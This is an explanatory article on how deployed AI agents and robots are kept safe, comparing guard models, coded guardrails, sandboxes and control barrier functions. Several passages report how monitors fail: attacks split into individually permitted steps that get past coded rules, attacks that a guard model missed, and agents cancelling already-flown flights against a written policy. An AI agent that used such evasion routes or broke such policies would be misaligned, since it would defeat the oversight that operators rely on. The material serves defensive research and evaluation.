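# General Safety Mechanisms and Domain-Specific Constraints for Deployed AI Agents

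## What makes a safety method general or domain-specific

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing a booking database, steering a car or moving a robot's arm, and chooses each one based on what has happened so far. Engineers keep agents safe with general mechanisms and domain-specific constraints. A general mechanism is a safety method that they apply to new tasks without rewriting it, such as safety training or running the agent on an isolated computer where it cannot damage anything outside. A domain-specific constraint is a limit on behaviour that someone writes from knowledge of one setting, such as a braking distance or a refund rule. Most deployed systems contain both, so engineers need to know which parts carry over to the next deployment and which parts an expert has to rewrite.

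Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to cancel and refund a flight they took last week. The controller, which is whatever chooses the agent's next action, is a language model in this example, and it proposes to call the cancellation tool. In one design, a guard model reads the conversation and the proposed call. A guard model is a separate neural network that judges whether to allow an agent's input, output or action. This one is instructed only to block harmful actions, and it blocks the call because it judges that refunding a used ticket would harm the airline. In the other design, a few lines of ordinary code look up the reservation, find a flown segment and block the call. Code like this, which uses no model judgment at the moment of enforcement, is called a symbolic guardrail.

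The example comes from a family of benchmarks that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested customer-service agents on simulated customers. Each agent received a written policy, the text or code that states what an agent may and may not do. The booking software enforced some of the policy's rules and left others to the agent. The airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lets an agent cancel only a whole trip that nobody has flown, and adds that the software does not check this. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) observed in a successor benchmark that an agent can cancel a flown flight because the rule reaches it only as text in a prompt. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into code, turns the same rule into a condition called "has_flown_segment" on the cancellation tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement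 for Agentic Systems* (2026) also blocks cancellation of flown reservations, separately from the other grounds for refusal.

If both designs were moved to a hotel chain, the guard model's instruction would need no editing, but nobody would know in advance whether the model would flag a refund for last week's stay as harmful. The code check would be useless because hotels have no flight segments.

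### Four places where domain knowledge enters

Knowledge of a setting can enter a safety method through the list of hazards, the model of how the world responds to an action, the numerical parameters, or the code that enforces the result. For a warehouse robot that must not run into people, the hazard is a collision. The model is the physics of braking, which gives a stopping distance of *v*²/(2*a*) for a robot moving at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a*. The parameters are the value of *a* and a safety margin. The enforcement code is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it is unsafe. This filter brakes the robot whenever the nearest person is closer than the stopping distance plus the margin.

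A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, needs 1 metre to stop. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 2 metres, and an engineer changes one number in the formula. If the robot starts carrying open cans of solvent, somebody has to add a hazard that the braking formula doesn't cover. Control barrier functions extend this kind of check to more complicated machines. Their mathematics stays the same from robot to robot, while the hazard, model and parameters change.

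A method can therefore be general in one part and specific in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, the guard model in its programming agent, Claude Code. The guard model's prompt is a fixed template with three slots. The template is the same for everyone and covers how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. The slots hold local knowledge: which servers and code repositories to trust, which categories of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. More than twenty block rules ship as defaults, so a new user can begin without writing any. The model of how the world responds is in the network's weights, where nobody can read it directly.

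A sandbox, which confines a program so that it cannot touch the rest of the machine, also has general enforcement code, but its settings depend on what the program is allowed to do. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

### Neural or symbolic, training or runtime

Both neural and coded safety methods can be general or domain-specific, although the best-known general methods are neural and the best-known domain-specific ones are coded. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes sandboxes such as Docker as confining the agent's process with features of the operating system. Such a sandbox is coded but general, because it works the same way whether the agent is booking flights or writing code. A hospital could also give a guard model its own rules on who may order which drug, and that method would be neural and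 domain-specific.

A safety method can be general or domain-specific regardless of when it is applied. Some methods shape the controller during training and others check its actions at runtime, and both kinds may or may not rely on knowledge of a particular setting.

| | General | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, at runtime | A sandbox around the agent's process | A check for flown segments before a cancellation |
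| Neural, at runtime | A guard model told to block harmful actions | A guard model given a hospital's rules |
| Neural, in training | Feedback from a model that applies one broad principle | Feedback from a model that applies a hospital's prescribing rules |
| Symbolic, in training | A penalty whenever the operating system logs a forbidden access | A penalty whenever a warehouse robot comes within half a metre of a person |

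In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained dialogue models on feedback from other AI models that applied a single broad rule, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from this rule and expressed no interest in power, though longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Those lists were detailed but not domain-specific, since a chatbot's stated desire for power is unwelcome in any conversation.

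### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer is how well a safety method still works when it faces a new task in the same domain, a new domain, or a new adversary. A method that still works after one of these changes can fail after another.

New tasks are the easiest test of whether a safety method is general. A check attached to an airline's cancellation tool applies to every task that uses that tool, however the customer words the request. A narrower rule can fail on new tasks. Hong and colleagues cite one that requires a web agent to ask permission before it clicks a "Create group" button. That rule has no effect when the same agent's next task is in an online shop.

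In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well safety methods transfer to new domains. They wrote rules in AgentSpec, a language for runtime checks, for four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. When they applied each set of rules to the other three settings, the rules caught none of the planted attacks in ten of the twelve pairings. A rule about Slack's message-sending tool, for example, does not apply to the workspace's email tool. A learned monitor that reads the agent's internal activations scored 0.85 to 0.96 at detecting attacks in a setting not included in its training data.

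The contrast is real but somewhat overstates the monitor's advantage. The monitor learned from three settings, while each set of rules came from only one. Outside Slack, the rules also caught little even in the setting they came from (2% to 6%, compared with 40% in Slack), because the agents seldom carried out the planted instruction, which left little to block.

Guard models that read a written policy also generalize fairly well to new domains. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a model trained on four domains of web tasks averaged 90.8% accuracy on an unseen fifth, compared with about 93% on the familiar ones. The model's ability to compare conduct with a policy carried over, but someone still has to write the policy.

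A new adversary can defeat a method even when the task and domain stay the same. In Slack, the AgentSpec rules of Wang and colleagues stopped every attack on all six models tested. When attacks were split into individually permitted steps, rules of the same kind never fired, and 80% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Guard models can also miss unfamiliar attacks, but developers can retrain or re-prompt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which the safety company Apollo Research shared successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the guard model against them, and Apollo retested the model on attacks that Apollo had withheld. The guard model caught about half of the attacks it had missed before. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

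### How to compare methods

The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks a stated safety requirement. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly with the safety method in place. Evaluations should measure the two separately. Yao and colleagues score a task by the final state of the database and the information given to the customer. They point out that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

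They also measure consistency, which an average success rate doesn't show. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimated chance that *k* trials all succeed is C(*c*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials scores 0.75 for one trial and 15/28, or about 0.54, for two. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its score for succeeding in all of eight trials was about 25%.

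A third quantity is the share of harmless actions that a method wrongly blocks. Lowering it usually lets more dangerous actions through. Claude Code's guard model uses a fast filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic found that the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreaching ones. Adding the review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates were measured on only 52 dangerous actions.

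Even a low rate of wrongful blocks per action can affect most long runs. At 0.4% per action, a run of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. The harm depends on what happens after the block. In Claude Code the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try another route, so a wrongful block typically leads to one retry. The AgentSpec rules in the Slack test were more disruptive for two of the six models, blocking 50% to 90% of harmless runs and reducing utility to 0.40 and 0.10.

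The last quantity is the expert work needed to move a method to a new setting. It has no standard unit, and few studies count the rules, hours or kinds of specialist involved. The need for expert work can still limit what gets built. Hong and colleagues did not code ten enforceable requirements for a medical-records agent because they had no medical expert to supply details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

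### The best case for each side

General mechanisms can cover hazards that nobody listed. A household robot should never serve whole blueberries to an infant or drape a blanket over a heater, and Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. They suggest that guardrails for these robots may need to be "safety generalists" too. Rule-writers have also made little progress with open-ended software agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none that stated checkable rules that apply across tasks. A guard model with sensible defaults also works from the first day without an expert present, and it may work better than the realistic alternative, human approval. In Anthropic's own study, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among routine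 approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the guard model caught 89%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The best argument for specific constraints is that people can check them, and sometimes prove that they hold. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists predictability, easier identification of violations, and resistance to manipulation among the advantages of clear rules, but adds that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. General safety training protects some settings much better than others. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that six models used tools safely in an average of 56% of human-resources scenarios but only 20% of education scenarios. When the main risks come from a few known actions, such as irreversible payments, an expert can write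 a rule for each and a programmer can test it.

### Guarantees and lower failure rates

A lower failure rate describes how an agent behaved in tests. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the share of airline runs with a violation fell from 52% to 20%. This was a large improvement, but it did not rule out any particular action. Even an agent that breaks no rule in 50 independent runs could have a true violation rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence, and that bound holds only while real customers resemble the test customers.

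A safety guarantee covers every case within stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides it into three components. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

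For the airline, the provable statement might be that the cancellation tool never runs on a reservation whose record shows a flown segment, whatever the customer writes or the language model proposes. This depends on the record being current. If the departure system updates it an hour late, the code will accept a cancellation from a passenger already in the air. The statement also covers only the cancellation tool, so an agent that issues the same amount as a travel certificate does not violate it.

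Moon and Varshney prove a guarantee of this type for the software framework around an agent. They treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action the interface permits, and a proof checker confirms that the framework produces only permitted effects whichever action the AI returns. The result doesn't depend on the AI's training or motives. It assumes that every outside effect passes through the checked interface, and it doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or hardware. Although an ordinary sandbox is symbolic, it offers no guarantee by this standard, because engineers have tested and audited the system beneath it but haven't proved it correct. Copy Fail, for example, is a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undetected for nearly a decade.

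Errors in the world model also accumulate. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Better models would help, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formally sound models of an AI system's environment as still challenging to construct. Designers of automatic controllers routinely write specifications, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the world model would have to cover whatever the advice might affect.

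## Control barrier functions on mobile robots and robot arms

Safety specifications are easiest to write for robots, because sensors can measure a robot's position and speed, and engineers can use physics to predict how both will change. A control barrier function turns such a specification into a condition that a safety filter can check for every proposed action. If an action fails, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes. If the engineer's model of the robot is right, the robot provably never leaves its safe states.

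### From a safe set to a safe action

The engineer first describes the robot by a state *x*, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and writes a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safe set, where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, should contain only states from which some available action keeps the robot inside the set. Distance to the nearest obstacle is usually a poor choice for *h* because it is still positive when a robot is one centimetre from a wall and moving toward it at full speed, although no action can then prevent a collision.

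Next comes a model of the robot's motion, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. Here *u* is the action, *f* describes how the state changes without any action, and *g* describes how strongly the action alters it. With this model, the computer can work out how fast *h* would rise or fall under any action. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Deep inside the safe set *h* is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge *h* is zero and may not fall at all. Any path that obeys the condition keeps *h* at or above *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property that control theorists call forward invariance. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, give the general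 version, in which any strictly increasing function that passes through zero can replace α*h*.

Many actions may satisfy the condition. If the controller proposes *u*₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* and the limits of the motors.

Because *u* enters the model linearly, this is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve one this small about a thousand times a second (Castañeda, Nishimura et al., *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, 2023), which is fast enough to check every motor command.

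### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is at distance *d* from a wall, moves towards it at speed *v* and can brake at up to *b*. Like the warehouse robot, it needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so a suitable barrier is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

Formal rules for the distance between cars start from the same stopping-distance formula. The distance falls at rate *v*, and the speed changes at the acceleration *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

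*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With *d* = 10 m, *v* = 6 m/s, *b* = 4 m/s² and α = 1, the barrier *h* is 5.5 and the cap on acceleration is about −0.33 m/s². If the controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter returns −0.33 m/s² and the cart slows gently. If it commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. When *h* reaches zero, the cap becomes −*b*, which is full braking.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. Halving it to 0.5 would lower the acceleration cap to −2.17 m/s², while doubling it to 2 would raise the cap to 3.33 m/s². The proof holds for all three values, so an engineer can tune α for smoothness or speed without compromising safety, as long as the model is correct.

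If a wet floor halves the true braking rate to 2 m/s², as it did for the warehouse robot, the filter can no longer guarantee that the cart stops before the wall. A cart travelling at 6 m/s, 4.5 m from the wall, is at the edge of the supposed safe set. The filter commands braking at 4 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². The cart therefore needs 9 m to stop, and it hits the wall at √(36 − 2 × 2 × 4.5), or about 4.2 m/s. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the cart can brake at 4 m/s².

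The wrong value of *b* causes trouble well before the cart reaches the edge. At 10 m the real cart could still stop with a metre to spare. A filter with the right value would cap acceleration at −1.67 m/s², but the filter with the wrong value allows −0.33 m/s². If the controller uses all the speed that this filter permits, within about a quarter of a second the cart can no longer stop in time.

### What another robot can reuse

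The barrier condition and the quadratic program can be reused with any controller because they need only its proposed action. An expert has to rewrite *h*, the dynamics *f* and *g*, and the actuator limits. These depend on one another. For example, the cart's braking limit appears in *h*, so changing the brakes means changing *h* too.

Finding a valid *h* is the hard part for complicated machines. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, automate much of this work. Their program simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the current state and records how close the robot comes to breaking a constraint. For the cart, with full braking as the fallback, the closest approach to the wall is exactly *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). For a new machine, the engineer supplies the dynamics, the constraints and the range of possible disturbances, and the program computes the barrier while the robot runs.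 The researchers applied it in simulation to a Segway, an F-16 fighter, a one-fifth-scale racing car and a point mass. The simulation must cover a long enough period. On the Segway, some unsafe states appeared safe with a 5-second horizon, but 10 seconds was enough.

They also encountered the cart's problem on real hardware, a small quadcopter. Their first filter treated the drone as a point mass that accelerated exactly as commanded. With α set to 5, the drone hit an obstacle on all six flight paths. A second filter simulated 64 possible patterns of acceleration error and used the worst, and the drone avoided collisions on all six paths. This method protects only against the kinds of error its designers choose to sample. The simpler filter also prevented collisions when α was small enough, because it intervened early enough to leave room for the model's errors, but the researchers point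 out that the right value is hard to know beforehand.

A filter that uses a dynamics model learned from data may not work with every controller. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted models to recorded flights and tightened the barrier condition by a margin meant to cover 95% of the model's errors. The margin covered about 95% of errors on new flights by the controller that had collected the data, but as little as 3% on flights by controllers the researchers trained later.

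The data caused this, because the original controller had nearly always responded to a given state with the same action. Only about 3% of the variation in its commands was independent of the state. The fitting procedure therefore could not separate the motors' effect from what the drone would have done anyway, and it got the direction of the effect wrong for one of the four motors. Collecting data with much larger random variations in the commands restored coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. The alternative, widening the margin, used up much of the motors' capacity to respond.

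Kushwaha and Biron's second remedy does not require trusting the model. They freeze the controller and filter, run fresh episodes, and use an exact statistical test to bound the probability that an episode is unsafe. This result is weaker than forward invariance, and each new controller must be tested on new episodes.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A more general approach builds safety into training. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost for events such as collisions, and looks for the controller that maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit κ. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so training adjusts the penalty for a collision automatically.

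The engineer has to specify the cost signal and the limit, but not the equations of motion or *h*, so the same algorithm can train a drone or a walking robot. However, the constraint applies only to an average. A limit of one collision per hundred runs allows a controller that collides every time it meets a particular doorway, if it meets that doorway only once in a hundred runs. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) likewise states that training-time methods give guarantees about the distribution of behaviour but do not ensure that each state satisfies the constraint once the robot is running.

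*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) compares constrained reinforcement learning with a barrier filter on a simulated quadcopter flying a figure of eight among obstacles. Across 20 tests, a controller trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method, averaged two collisions in undisturbed flight and seven under disturbances. With a barrier filter, there were no collisions in either condition after the researchers excluded outliers. That exclusion weakens the result, since rare collisions are the ones a filter is supposed to prevent. The engineers had also anticipated the disturbances and designed the barrier to withstand them.

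A test on a real robot removes some of that doubt. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) took the three best PPO-Lagrangian controllers from simulation and ran them on a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. Their collision rate was 24.9%, and they reached the goal 72.7% of the time. The same controllers with a barrier filter had no collisions and always reached the goal, though these averages come from only ten trajectories. Kushwaha and Biron found a similar effect in a larger simulated sample. Of 120 controllers trained by baseline methods, 78 passed the safety test without a filter and 114 passed with one.

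A new task can also undo what constrained training has learned. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) compares PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained training method, with a filter that learns, for each state, a flat boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. When the task changed, so did the set of starting states from which PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe, while the set for a filter trained by reinforcement learning remained similar. This may be because constrained training produces one controller that mixes safety with the task's reward, whereas a filter represents safety separately.

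### The cost in utility

Adding a barrier filter can make a robot worse at its task. In the simulated transport tasks of *SAGE* (2026), adding one to a learned controller cut the number of steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. The controller had learned to carry loads without a filter, and the filter's corrections disrupted that behavior. Training the controller with the filter raised success to 71.0% and cut collisions to 0.5 steps per thousand. The robots dropped their load in 20.8% of runs, compared with 37.4% when the filter was added only after training.

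When a learner trains with a filter, the filter may turn many different proposals into the same executed action. The learner then has no way to tell which proposals are better, and training can stall. This happened in four of ten training runs in Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, until they added a penalty for each correction the filter made.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters a humanoid robot's actions only during training, when it also rewards the robot for choosing actions that need no correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. An expert still has to write the barrier for training, and nothing blocks an unsafe action at runtime if the robot meets a situation that its training did not cover.

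### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Designing *h* takes the most expertise, so many researchers have tried to learn it. Robey and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the dynamics and has recordings of an expert operating the system safely. They train *h* to be positive at the recorded states and negative in a thin layer around them. They also require the expert's action at each recorded state to satisfy the barrier condition, which shows that at least one safe action exists there.

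This guarantees the condition only at the recorded points. To cover the gaps between them, the researchers bound how quickly *h* and the terms in the condition can change. If the data are dense enough for that bound, the condition holds everywhere in the demonstrated region, and the guarantee is as strong as for a handwritten barrier. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten samples along each dimension means a hundred points for a two-dimensional system and a million for a six-dimensional one, although demonstrations help by confining the data to the part of the space that matters.

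Robey and colleagues verified every condition for a two-dimensional example. They then tested barriers for two simulated aircraft on a collision course, a six-dimensional problem. One barrier was learned from an automatic controller's flights and another from people steering the aircraft in a web-based game. Both kept the aircraft separated for every starting position tested, and by wider gaps than a handwritten barrier did. The proof treats states outside the demonstrated region as off limits. In the two-dimensional example, the system returned to the safe set even from some of those states, though without a guarantee.

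Castañeda and colleagues built a filter that works from camera images and does not assume known dynamics. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a second predicts how this state responds to actions. The recorded demonstrations contain only safe behaviour, so the researchers had to generate unsafe examples. They trained a model to imitate the demonstrator, picked actions to which it assigned low probability, and labelled the predicted results of those actions as unsafe. The filter therefore steers the robot away from anything unlike the demonstrations, whether or not it is dangerous.

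In a simulated room with an obstacle, the filter reduced the share of time in collision or out of bounds from 46.7% to 0.3%. In a simulated corridor, where the underlying controller drove a car straight ahead, the share of time in contact with a wall fell from 81% to 1.6%. The driving data were 450 short recordings of a person at the controls. Training encourages the barrier condition only at sampled points, without Robey and colleagues' bounds on the gaps between them, so the filter does not guarantee invariance.

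### Offline data and unfamiliar states

A filter changes where the robot goes, which can take it to states missing from the filter's training data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) addresses this problem for cases where collecting new data would be costly or dangerous. The method starts from a fixed set of safe and unsafe recordings and adds one term to the training objective. At each safe state, it samples random actions, predicts the states they lead to, and uses the added term to lower the barrier's value at those states. The other training terms keep the value high at states that the recordings show to be safe.

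In tests of navigation from overhead images, a controller trained to imitate the recordings collided in 36% of runs and reached its goal in 98% when it had no filter. Adding an ordinary learned barrier cut collisions to 6% but also cut success to 68%. With the cautious version of the barrier, the controller had no collisions in 50 runs and reached its goal in 86% of them.

A learned filter can also make a robot less safe. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, five controllers had an average cost of 1.49 without a filter, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. The ordinary learned barrier raised the average to 2.34, and Castañeda and colleagues' method raised it to 5.1. The cautious barrier lowered it to 0.59, though one of the five controllers still exceeded the limit. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the ordinary barrier did badly because this task takes the robot further from the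 barrier's training data. Castañeda and colleagues' method also failed on a simple two-dimensional navigation task, where the recordings lay close together and many of the invented "unsafe" states coincided with safe ones. Their rule for identifying unfamiliar states had worked well on their own data but did not carry over to this task, so it needs checking on each new dataset.

These filters still use a learned dynamics model at runtime, and its errors add to those of the barrier. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi et al., 2025) instead learns a function of both state and action that directly rates whether an action keeps the system safe, so the filter needs no prediction step. The safety guarantee requires a known safe controller to learn from and a bound on the learning error. If the function is learned through reinforcement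 learning instead, the error may be unbounded and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Barriers from onboard sensing

All the handwritten examples so far assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a barrier for a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor that enters unknown places without a map. The barrier takes as input the drone's velocity and the latest scan from its LiDAR, a laser range sensor, reduced to 32 distances in a horizontal ring. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulated scans of randomly placed obstacles. Each new scan defines a new safe set around the drone. If the drone is outside the new set, the filter briefly keeps enforcing the previous one, using the velocity to estimate how far the drone has moved since the earlier scan.

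In simulation, the researchers accelerated the drone at a constant rate towards pillars and walls, so that it was bound to crash without a filter. With the filter, 95.0% to 99.7% of runs ended without a collision, depending on the number of pillars, sensor noise and delay. The rates were lowest with a delay of a tenth of a second. The method's proof requires a valid barrier for every possible scan, but the trained network failed the barrier condition on 1.1% of held-out samples.

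The same network then flew the real drone without retraining. In a hallway full of obstacles, the underlying controller only commanded forward acceleration. The filter deflected the drone around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last panel. In a forest, a human operator tried to fly the drone into a tree trunk and a spruce, and the filter slowed the drone and turned it away both times. This is good evidence of transfer because both places were new to the network and the operator was in effect an adversary, but it comes from only two demonstrations.

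The physical limits remain specific to the drone. The filter uses ranges of up to 4 m and assumes a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². By the cart's formula, the drone can therefore stop for an obstacle at the edge of its view only if it is flying at 4 m/s or slower. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move, which a person walking into the drone's path would violate even if the LiDAR measured every distance perfectly.

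### Spills and other hazards without a formula

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets can spill them without colliding with anything. The contents of a soft bag are hard to describe with an equation, but a person can tell from a picture whether the sweets are on the table. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgments in place of a handwritten *h*. Its filter relies on a world model, a network that turns camera images into latent states and predicts how actions will change them. People label recorded images as spilled or not spilled. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates, for each latent state and action, how far from a spill the arm can stay in the future.

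Earlier filters of this kind switched abruptly to a backup controller when danger was near. Nakamura and colleagues wanted the smaller corrections that a control barrier function makes, but found two obstacles. First, the output of a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels jumps at the boundary, so it is nearly the same for risky and safe actions until the last moment. They added a training penalty that makes the output change gradually. Second, the safety estimates were poor for ordinary lifting actions because the training data contained mainly very cautious ones, so they drew half of the data from a controller attempting the task. In one experiment, the robot spilled the sweets in 20% of trials when its filter was trained without this mixture.

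At runtime the filter rates up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and chooses the acceptable one closest to the controller's proposal. The team tested it on a real arm, running 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to backup controller | 0% | 62% | 38% |
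| Latent barrier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than the unfiltered arm, because it stopped the arm whenever the controller chose a bad grasp. The latent barrier guided the hand towards a better grasp. No spills in 60 trials is a strong result for such a hazard, but the true spill rate could still be nearly 5% at 95% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot offer a formal guarantee, because the states and dynamics are learned and the safety estimates are approximate.

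All of the latent barrier's stalls came from one starting position, where it completed only 40% of lifts. Although the filter accepts any controller, it sometimes moved the arm from that start into positions that were absent from the underlying controller's training, and the controller could not finish the task. Applying the method to a different hazard, such as tearing the bag, would require new labels and recordings that show the hazard. Dangers that depend on what an object is for, such as a blanket near a heater, also raise the problem of who decides which images count as failures.

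## Copying a safe teacher on new tasks: the quadcopter and customer-records experiments

Developers cannot train an agent on every task users will give it, so they train on a sample and hope that both the agent's competence and its safe habits carry over to the rest. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe habits carry over less well, and that better training may not fully solve the problem. They argue that when the task changes, the right way to do it safely can change more sharply than the right way to do it with no regard for safety.

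### Safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues divide safety into risk avoidance and risk handling. Risk avoidance means staying out of states the agent knows to be dangerous, such as a restricted area. Risk handling means coping with trouble the agent cannot avoid, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message. A drone that avoids every obstacle in calm air may still crash in a storm.

The experiments use imitation learning, in which a student network learns from a teacher's examples to choose the same action as the teacher in each situation. The teacher is a controller that already does the job. One student copies a safe teacher, and another copies an unsafe teacher that pursues the same goals but ignores the risks. The researchers then give both students new tasks and measure imitation error, the distance between a student's actions and the ones its own teacher would have chosen.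 They do not compare rewards, because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn.

### How sharply the right controller changes

The mathematical argument concerns a simple kind of system, whose state *x* becomes

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Dw*

at the next step. Here *u* is the action and *w* is a disturbance such as wind. The matrix *A* describes how much of the old state persists, while *B* and *D* describe how strongly actions and disturbances change it. A task is a matrix *Q* that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and a fixed matrix *R* sets the price of effort. The controller multiplies the state by a matrix of gains, *K*, and the best gains depend on the task. The unsafe teacher uses the gains that minimise the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe teacher minimises the cost under the worst disturbance of limited total size, a property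 called *H*∞-robustness. The theory therefore covers risk handling but not risk avoidance.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. For the function that maps a task to controller gains, it measures how sharply the right gains change with the task. If the constant is 2, tasks that are 0.1 apart never need gains more than 0.2 apart, so a student can use the right gains for one task as a good estimate for the other. If the constant is 50, the gains could be 5 apart.

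Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(*K*safe) / Lip(*K*unsafe) ≥ α³ / (‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)),

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when deviations persist longest in the same direction in which actions are strongest and cheapest. The proof assumes that deviations fade quickly and that the matrices are symmetric and commute, which lets the researchers split the system into independent one-dimensional ones. It also needs a mild technical condition on α.

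### The one-dimensional case

In one dimension the matrices are ordinary numbers and α is 1. With |*B*| = 0.5 and *R* = 1, the right-hand side becomes 1/(3|*A*|). If a tenth of each deviation persists to the next step (|*A*| = 0.1), the safe constant is at least 3.3 times the unsafe one. At |*A*| = 0.35, close to the largest value the proof allows, the bound is about 0.95. A bound below 1 does not show which controller changes more sharply.

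The constants can be calculated exactly in one dimension. As the penalty *q* rises from zero, the safe gain grows linearly with slope |*B*|/(*R*(1 − |*A*|)). It levels off at |*A*|/|*B*|, where the action cancels everything that would otherwise persist. The unsafe gain follows a curve that is steepest at *q* = 0, where its slope is |*A*||*B*|/(*R*(1 − *A*²)). The ratio of the safe slope to the unsafe slope is 1 + 1/|*A*|, which is 11 at |*A*| = 0.1 and about 3.9 at |*A*| = 0.35. The theorem's bound is therefore loose, and the safe constant is larger in both cases. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the constants for random systems with four and eight dimensions. The safe constant was consistently larger, even in systems that violated the proof's conditions.

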